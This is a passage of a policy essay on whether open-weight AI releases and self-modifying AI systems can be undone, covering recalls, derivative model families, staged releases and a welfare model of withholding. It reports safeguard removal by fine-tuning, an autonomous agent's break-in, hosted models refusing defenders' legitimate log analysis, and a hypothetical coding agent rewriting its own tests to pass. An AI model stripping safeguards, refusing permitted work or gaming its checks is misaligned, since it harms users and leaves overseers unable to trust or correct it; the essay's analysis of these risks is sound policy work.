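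Punishment is even less adequate for AI because people can copy models quickly. The court convicted He 13 months after his announcement, when his edits were in three children too young to pass them on. In that time, people could copy and alter a published model many times. A prison sentence might deter other developers, but it would do little about the model already released.

Commercial pressure is also much stronger in AI, although Vermeer lists it as a similarity because investors expect great benefits from both technologies. AI companies already compete for customers and earn money from their models. No company publicly planned gene-edited babies until 2025, and the first to do so closed within a year. The germline rule has therefore been little tested against the kind of commercial pressure that an AI rule would face from the start.

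Microsoft has drawn a different lesson from gene editing. A case study by the law professor Alta Charo and the geneticist Andy Greenfield, in Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, points out that people's responses to gene editing depend on whether they see it as a continuation of older breeding methods or as something new. A related podcast, *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz, 2025), discusses the American practice of regulating the uses of gene editing rather than the technique itself. Daniel Kluttz, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wants to treat AI the same way, because the risks of a general-purpose model depend on who uses it and for what.

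Regulating uses makes sense for a hospital that buys a diagnostic system, since a regulator can inspect the hospital. It also suits companies that sell general-purpose models, because it puts more of the burden on particular uses. It works less well for published weights, whose users may be anonymous and in any country. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* itself reports that early choices in designing a testing system are hard to undo later, which is a reason not to settle on regulating uses alone.

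Charo's account of how regulators choose their controls is more helpful. A new drug needs approval before it can be sold because it is unfamiliar and could cause serious injury. Most foods made from familiar ingredients can be sold without approval, and the FDA can remove them if a problem appears. She adds that a lifelong change to a person increases the risk because an error would have greater consequences. The food approach depends on being able to recall the product. A regulator could use it for many hosted AI models, but the drug approach fits better when a company wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

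## Whether an open-weight release can be undone

To recall an open-weight model, its developer would have to find every copy of the weights and every model derived from them, then get each owner to delete what they have. No developer seems to have managed this with a model that many people wanted. Publishing weights is therefore a clear example for premise 1, that some actions cannot be undone. It is less clear how much the surviving copies matter, since some models need expensive hardware and most go out of date.

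### Where the copies go

Developers usually publish weights on a platform such as Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. A developer can take down its page, but each earlier download is a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 and which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

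Many of those downloads are probably repeats, but a recall would fail even with far fewer copies, because any copy that survives can be used to make more. Suppose there are only 1,000 copies, and the developer has a 99% chance of getting each one deleted. On average ten would survive, and the chance that none would is about one in 23,000.

Some people who download a model repost it elsewhere, such as on other platforms or on torrent networks, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another and there is no central server to shut down. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software and contrasts them with the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Nobody can count the copies of a file the way an inspector can count centrifuges in a factory.

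Other copies are private, and the developer may not know they exist. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified computers that have no outside connection, without any relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI has just as little control over a copy on a student's laptop.

People also make derivative models by fine-tuning the original, compressing it or merging it with another model. Deleting the original doesn't delete these. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's parent from its weights, or hide a watermark in the weights before release. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that people can get around these techniques with some effort. Even once a copy has been identified, its owner would still have to delete it.

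Models that other developers have trained on the original's outputs are the hardest to trace, because they may contain none of its weights. Anyone who has the original's weights can keep generating training data for such models indefinitely.

A license often gives the developer little legal remedy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading open models have permissive licenses, which let people copy, alter and use the model for any purpose. Stricter licenses are hard to enforce. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Chinese military projects allegedly used Meta's open models even though the license prohibited it.

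The developer can't rely on the model's safeguards either. Some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out. Others are behaviors trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute wrote that people could undo existing safeguards of this second kind in minutes, with a few dozen training examples. Only one person needs the skill, because they can publish the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

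### Two attempts to take weights back

In February 2023, Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page for the software.

About two weeks later, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to that project and all the copies its users had made, 403 in total. This made the model harder to find but didn't affect the torrents or the files people already had. Meta told reporters that it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023), and it later published more capable Llama models for anyone to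 download, which suggests it did not regard the leak as a disaster.

Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024. Its researchers deleted a model called WizardLM-2 a few hours after publishing it because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to their statement quoted by Android Authority. By then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had already started offering it to customers.

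Within two weeks a GitHub user had compiled a list, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, with a warning that nobody had checked whether the copies matched the originals. A failed recall can therefore make things slightly worse, because people who still want the model have to get it from strangers, who may have altered it.

Microsoft could revoke its decision but could not reverse the effects. A developer is unlikely to notice a mistake sooner than Microsoft did, and most dangers would take longer to discover than a skipped test.

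Neither case is good evidence that irreversible releases are harmful. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missing test and had not announced any danger. Image models provide stronger evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The developers of the original models cannot switch those versions off.

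### Two hosted models withdrawn and restored

The provider of a hosted model can correct this sort of mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

A government can also force a provider to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and much of what outsiders know about its reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. The company said the government believed it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement quoted in Just Security's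 *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the company can't check the nationality of so many users. Tech Policy Press reported that the government let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again about two weeks later. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

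Both the withdrawal and the decision to end it took effect quickly, and access came back in steps. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped the company from distributing them, but it could not have stopped anyone who had a copy from using it. Even with hosted models, the order could only prevent further use and could not undo what users had already learned or built with them.

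The case shows that a recall was possible, but not that it was wise. The recall cut off many people the order did not cover, including Americans, as well as allied governments that already relied on Mythos. If a model is easy to withdraw, a government can also withdraw it for poor reasons, and its users have no copy to keep using.

### How traits pass down model families

People make new models from open-weight models, and sometimes make further models from those. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees that connect each original to its descendants. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 derivative models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants. Five are fine-tuned, and the other 13 are quantized, meaning that they store each weight less precisely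 to save memory. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own.

Most lines in that family ended quickly, and in many other families, most models also came directly from the base model. But some models were nearly 40 generations from their base model. Those generations accumulated in the few years Hugging Face has existed, while 40 human generations would take about 1,000 years.

Laufer and colleagues tested whether models inherit traits by comparing the labels attached to each model, such as its license, languages and task, which they treated as a kind of DNA. Models from the same family had more in common than models chosen at random, as one would expect if traits were inherited.

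The comparison with biology then fails. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models were more alike than parent and child. If each copy of a model instead changed one trait in ten at random, a child would match its parent on 90% of traits, but two siblings would match on only about 81%, because each would have its own changes. The finding suggests that the people who adapt a model tend to change it in the same direction. For instance, derivative models usually list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English.

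A model can also have several parents, from different families, if someone merges their weights. Its developer can deliberately change an inherited trait, whereas the descendants of an edited embryo keep the edit unless chance or medicine removes it. That change may repair a flaw in the model or remove a safeguard.

Legal restrictions are among the traits that get lost. In about 320,000 recorded cases where one model descended from another, the license changed 15% of the time, usually to a more permissive one. Google's license for its Gemma models bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the license. When a Gemma derivative has a different license, the new one is most often one of two standard licenses without these terms. Laufer and colleagues note that this may violate the original agreement. Someone who downloads the derivative may never learn about Google's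 restrictions.

This study examined labels, not the models' behavior or weights, so it can't show whether dangerous abilities or hidden faults pass from a model to its descendants. It also missed unrecorded relationships. Still, a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it very likely keeps most of the parent's abilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in a popular original model can spread to many products at once.

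### What limits the harm from surviving copies

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that a developer can't roll back an open-weight release, but says that stopping downloads can slow its spread. This may greatly reduce the release's effect, especially if done early. The ten largest model families that Laufer and colleagues studied grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveled off, so removing the original before the rapid phase might prevent many derivatives. But this depends on few people wanting the model in its first hours, which was not true of WizardLM-2. Hugging Face also has trouble finding models that break its rules because it hosts so many.

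Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and a computer needs to keep most of that in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Ordinary computers don't have enough fast memory for this. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from altering the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

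People who lack the hardware to run a model can quantize it, which can cut the memory it needs by half or more, usually with some loss of quality. They can also rent access from a hosting company, as OctoAI's customers did with WizardLM-2. But a government can locate and penalize hosting companies, so it could order them to drop a model. For a very large model, this would be a partial recall that stopped most casual users but not a state or a rich criminal group with its own chips.

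A partial recall could change the decision about whether to publish. In the earlier example with invented numbers, immediate release became the better choice if a recall could prevent more than a sixth of the possible loss. How much a recall could prevent depends on who would cause the harm. Hosting companies could prevent much of the fraud committed by thousands of small criminals, but could do very little to stop one well-equipped group trying to make a weapon. A recall also becomes less effective as hardware gets cheaper.

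Models also go out of date. According to Özcan and colleagues, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were general-purpose models less than a year old. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can speed this up by replacing a harmful model with a safer one. Honest users would probably switch, but someone who wants the old model because it lacks safeguards would not.

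Whether an outdated model remains dangerous depends on what it can do. A model that finds weaknesses in software becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used newer models to find and fix the same weaknesses. But instructions for making a poison remain just as effective after a better model appears.

Users may also come to depend on a model, which makes it harder to give up. A company that has built its products around an open-weight model can delete its copy in seconds, but it then has to rebuild and retest whatever relied on the model.

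Dependence on a model is a different kind of irreversibility from the developer's inability to recall copies. It also affects hosted models, so it is a weak reason to single out open weights. With open weights, though, the company can choose when to switch, which Anthropic's customers could not do in June.

These limits don't make a recall possible, but they make its absence matter less for some models than for others. If a small model is no better than its rivals, its release leaves almost nothing to undo. If a model could help a capable group cause mass deaths, a single surviving copy may be enough for the group to do so.

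### Safety work before release

A developer that can't repair a model after publishing it has to do most of the safety work beforehand. Tse and colleagues published a framework for that work in November 2026. It comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that this could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents.

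Filtering appears to work best when developers remove a whole field of knowledge. It does little to make a model refuse harmful requests or avoid offensive language. A model trained without material on biological weapons can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a textbook, and many models can now search the web. People can also fine-tune the model on the missing material. Casper and colleagues point out that a model may resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but that running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker may have more trouble obtaining the right training data.

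Results also vary between models. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that have both harmful and useful applications, such as hacking. Defending computer systems takes many of the same skills as attacking them, so removing the harmful ability could damage the useful one.

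Developers have also tried, with less success, to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have defeated some of the best methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

Since other people can alter a published model, testing it as released may understate the danger. In a worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes the model to be as dangerous as possible and measures what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks, but other open models had similar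 scores, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI compared its new model with what was already available, which is a way to estimate marginal risk. The test at least gave OpenAI evidence about the version an attacker might make. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Passing a worst-case test is limited evidence of safety because testers can try only the methods they know. Someone may find a better method a year later and apply it to the same weights. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe".

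Developers can also give people access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security specialists vetted by Z.AI first tried the model under controlled conditions, other users then got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. This is close to the small trial recommended in the economic theory, because Z.AI could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights.

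A staged release keeps that option open only if the developer keeps the weights. Meta also limited LLaMA to approved researchers, but it gave them the weights, and the model leaked within weeks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a weaker barrier. Users must accept an acceptable use policy before they can download the model, but its license allows them to redistribute it. The record of who accepted the policy could help an investigator, but it doesn't stop the weights from spreading.

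Engineers are looking for ways to let people run a model without fully possessing it. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, or encrypt the weights so that they run only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that the encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas gpt-oss-120b has more than a hundred billion.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full if the risk is acceptable for both the original and any versions others might make from it. It should release a yellow model only in stages or to selected users, and should not release a red model. Because a developer loses most of its other controls when it publishes weights, Tse and colleagues think the level at which an ability counts as dangerous should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. This holds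 an irreversible action to a stricter standard, much like the one for editing embryos.

The framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. Developers must weigh a model's abilities, its likely users, the settings in which those users will run it and society's defenses, with no formula for combining these factors. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to choose green. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each of five releases raised the total risk by 10%, it would rise by 61% overall, even though each release looked acceptable by itself.

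If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the framework can only recommend measures for others to take, such as the platforms that host copies. Withholding a model that one developer considers too dangerous to publish may also achieve little, because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, another developer can publish a similar one with hardly any testing.

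## The lasting costs of withholding a model

Premise 3 of the argument for a higher bar was that the loss from waiting is smaller than the value of the option it preserves. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a company that waited lost only the first period's benefit. Defenders of open weights think the example leaves out most of the loss. They think withholding models leaves software unprotected, makes countries dependent on a few foreign companies and pushes AI use towards places with less oversight. Some of that damage could outlast the restriction.

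Technology companies made this case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on July 24, 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft counts more than 270 signers, including itself, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. The signers concede that developers can't control weights once they are published. Some of them also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia.

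### Defenders without tools

The signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The best example so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an autonomous AI agent. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that the company's security team asked hosted models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

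Hosted models can fail defenders in an emergency, but that doesn't mean the weights have to be public. Commey suggests that critical organizations could keep a vetted private copy of a model, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders they have identified. The break-in didn't depend on published weights, since OpenAI traced it mainly to an unreleased research model it was testing with reduced safeguards.

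Publishing a model also doesn't let every defender use it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and recommended running it on at least 64 specialized chips. A small hospital can download that model but would have to rent computers to run it.

### Dependence on a few providers

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly about countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing centers, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. For most other countries, adapting someone else's published weights is one of the few ways to control a capable model.

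Falling prices don't solve this problem. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But a country that rents a cheap hosted model still sends its data abroad and can adapt the model only as far as the provider allows.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do. The developer can also retire the model, and scientists then can't repeat their experiments on it. If many products rely on the same closed model, they may all fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues doubt, however, that open weights do much to reduce the concentration of power among chip makers and cloud companies.

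Dependence on a provider may be hard to reverse, like the schools' reliance on chatbots in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. Because it builds up gradually, it is a much stronger argument against indefinite restrictions than against a delay of a few weeks, which creates hardly any dependence.

### Where the demand goes

If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through unapproved channels, countries to rely more on foreign cloud services, and customers to move to providers outside Western rules. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall by much.

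His evidence for this is mostly indirect. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% said their organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Neither example involves withheld weights, and the smuggling case doesn't show how many chips the export controls kept out of China.

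DeepSeek's R1 is more relevant. The company trained it under American chip restrictions and published the weights in January 2025, and an American rule against publishing weights would not have applied. Gomes accepts that subsidized access to a monitored cloud service could keep much of the demand where someone can audit it, so he objects to restriction without such an alternative.

### Marginal risk

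How much a restriction achieves depends on what people could do without the model. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues recommend assessing it in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defenses that already exist.
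4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the assessments incomplete. They then assessed two cases themselves and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on an ordinary laptop or phone.

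The first of these judgments is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Estimates of marginal risk need to be repeated as models and defenses change.

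The estimate also depends on how risky the hosted alternative is. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, at a cost of less than 20 cents. An open release adds less risk when the alternative is a hosted model this weak than when it is a secure one, although a provider can repair its service afterwards.

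The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) presents marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology, as one way to decide which models developers can safely publish. It warns that marginal risk is hard to estimate because a model's effects depend on what people do with it after release, and that small increases can add up. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the baseline for this comparison a "moving target". OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss on such a comparison, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

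Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so successive developers can each truthfully report a low marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps don't count the benefits lost by withholding a model. Those losses, like the dangers of release, depend on what is already available. If an equally capable model is already public, releasing a new one adds little danger, and withholding it takes little from defenders. A restriction hurts defenders more than attackers only if attackers can get substitutes that defenders can't.

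### Whom a restriction delays

Commey builds a mathematical model around this difference. It has three groups of people. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a criminal organization, can steal weights, distill a hosted model or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organizations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. A developer with a potentially dangerous model chooses among four policies:

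- **Controlled access:** it hosts the model or limits who can use it, and never publishes the weights.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** it publishes at once, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes at once with few safeguards.

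Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. The average wait in years is 1 divided by the yearly rate. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average wait is just over a year for adversaries and about 17 months for defenders.

To compare the two groups, Commey calculates how long each can expect to have the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate of *r*, that time is *a* / (*r*(*a* + *r*)), where *a* is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. The time rises with *a*, so restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, restriction gives adversaries the equivalent of 2.09 years and defenders 1.90. Immediate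 release would give each group 2.86.

After one year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute, and defenders have a 50% chance. If both groups could use the model immediately, releasing it at the start would raise these chances by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Defenders would gain more because they were less likely to have a substitute already. The result reverses if adversaries would wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders only eight months. Release would then add about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after one year as to defenders'.

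This condition is about access and does not settle which policy is better. Opportunistic adversaries have few substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. The same ability may also do more harm when attackers use it than good when defenders do. A restriction can therefore be the right choice even if it gives adversaries an advantage in access. Nobody has measured either rate.

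### Head starts for defenders

A defender-first window seems like an attractive compromise, but it gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish protecting their systems in time. They have to do so before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Let *d* be the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish, *a* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and *T* the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

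*d* / (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*)*T*))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries if the window never closes. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window closing.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (*d* = 0.5), adversaries need three months (*a* = 4), and the window lasts one year. The first part is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the second is about 0.989, so the window succeeds about 11% of the time. A longer window hardly helps, because even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. With Commey's baseline rates, under which defenders need about five months, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time.

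Z.AI's window for GLM-5.3 was two weeks. At the baseline rates, a window that short would succeed about 9% of the time. The figure would be about the same without any adversaries, because defenders would seldom finish in two weeks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, but listing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it.

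A larger effort shows how slow repairs can be. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, of which the Cloud Security Alliance counts only 97 (6%) as confirmed patched.

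Some of those reports were probably recent, so the eventual share may be much higher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and criticized Anthropic for not releasing the details. Still, the figures suggest that two weeks is far too short for most repairs. Commey recommends ending a window when defenders reach specific goals, such as tested patches for the most widely used software. That would be better than a fixed date, but adversaries would keep looking for substitutes in the meantime.

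OpenAI and Anthropic have set no such end date. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. This gives registered defenders more time, but a volunteer who maintains a small project may never get access.

### Commey's results and the cost he assumes

Commey compares the four policies by adding up each one's benefits and subtracting its harms, giving less weight to later years. He then subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between policies matter. He repeats the calculation for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, first within his reference ranges and then within narrower and wider ones. The table gives his baseline results and how often each policy ranks first.

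| Policy | Baseline welfare | Best, reference ranges | Best, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

At the baseline, the defender-first window performs slightly better than the alternatives. Its best length is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

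The shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of cases with the narrow ranges but almost ties for first with the wide ones. Minimally restricted weights are best in 0.5% of cases with the narrow ranges and 10.6% with the wide ones. Within the reference ranges, how often controlled access is best depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. It is best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse is lowest and 38.2% where it is highest. Its share falls only from 25.3% to 12.9% when adversaries find substitutes faster.

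The one-time cost of irreversibility is an assumption too. Commey sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access, without data for any of these numbers. Putting other values for safeguarded release into his formulas, with everything else at the baseline, changes the winner:

- Below about 0.27, immediate safeguarded release is best.
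- Between about 0.27 and 1.2, the defender-first window is best.
- Above about 1.2, controlled access is best.

None of Commey's ranges for this cost goes above 0.90. Someone who thinks a release could contribute to a catastrophe would choose a much higher number and reach a different conclusion from the same model. But the baseline favors restriction by setting the cost of controlled access at zero, even though a theft from the provider or political control over it could also do lasting damage. When Commey raises that cost in his tests, controlled access wins less often.

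The discount rate makes these assumed costs more important. At a rate of 0.35, a harm ten years from now counts for 3% of the same harm today, so most long-term effects can influence the result only through the one-time costs. Commey never varies this rate. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer should measure, such as how quickly defenders patch their systems, than for deciding whether to publish.

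### Whether releasing later is good enough

Advocates of caution reply that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't undo publication. Tse and colleagues regard this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing open-weight risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

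Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered the open letter within days. He agreed that open weights expand access and strengthen competition, and he opposed banning them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His company sells access to hosted models, so he too has a commercial interest, but he raises a serious problem with the signers' argument. They assume that broad access helps defenders, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, but defending against it would take years.

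If Amodei is right about biology, the asymmetry should be reason enough to withhold the weights of a model with that ability. Defenders would gain little from having the weights, since developing and distributing vaccines is what slows them down, and vetted researchers could use a hosted version. Waiting would therefore do relatively little harm, and the developer could still publish the weights later if tests showed that the danger was small or better defenses reduced it.

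The asymmetry is a weaker reason to wait when the developer can't keep others from getting the ability. According to UK AI Security Institute figures that Commey cites, leading open-weight models now match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the earlier example, waiting is no longer worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-six chance that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model anyway.

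Publishing a model later also doesn't make up for everything lost in the meantime. It can't recover records that thieves stole from an unprotected hospital, and it may not free a government that has spent years building on one company's service. These losses grow with time, which is a reason to keep a restriction short.

Some supporters of open weights accept part of the cautious argument. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, calls irreversibility the strongest reason to restrict a release. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had met the first condition, though he thought one eventually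 would.

The clear evidence this test requires may arrive only after the weights are public, when blocking them is useless. A temporary hold while testers look for that evidence should require less proof than a permanent block, because it does less harm and the government can lift it. Buytaert's second condition would still apply, since holding back one company's model for three months does little good if a rival will publish a similar one next week.

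## AI systems that change themselves or build their successors

Publishing a model's weights gives copies to strangers, but an AI system that changes itself may never leave its developer's computers, so the developer can usually return to an earlier version. Most self-modification therefore looks more like a somatic edit than a germline one. It starts to resemble a germline edit when a successor learns from the changed system, because restoring the old version doesn't change the successor.

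Whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, points out that if a separate program adjusts a model's weights, the model hasn't modified itself, but the system containing both has. When rolling back a change, the boundary matters less than which part changed and how far the results have spread.

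### What a rollback can restore

| What changes | How to roll it back | What can defeat the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (notes on past tasks) | Delete the new notes | The system has already acted on them |
| Instructions (standing text that guides behavior) | Restore the old text | Users have built their work around the new behavior |
| Code and tools | Restore the old program | Other programs rely on the new one, or it has leaked data |
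| Weights | Load a saved copy | Every saved copy already has the fault |
| The next model's training | Retrain the successor without the faulty model's help | Retraining costs too much, or the successor has successors of its own |

Any of these rollbacks can fail if the fault is found too late. If a developer saves a copy every week and keeps the last eight, a fault that goes unnoticed for ten weeks will be in all of them. Storage is cheap compared with training, so keeping more copies is an easy precaution, but someone still has to work out which copy was the last one without the fault.

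A rollback also restores only the system. If an agent has spent a month giving refunds to customers who weren't entitled to them, deleting the note that led it to do so won't recover the money.

The hardest faults to notice may be in the standard a system uses to judge its own changes. Koch distinguishes changing a rule of behavior, changing the procedure that revises such rules, and changing the criterion for deciding which revisions to keep. Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own program and keeps each version that passes a set of tests. If it can also rewrite the tests, a faulty version may pass, and nobody will know there is anything to undo. Developers can avoid this by preventing the agent from changing the tests.

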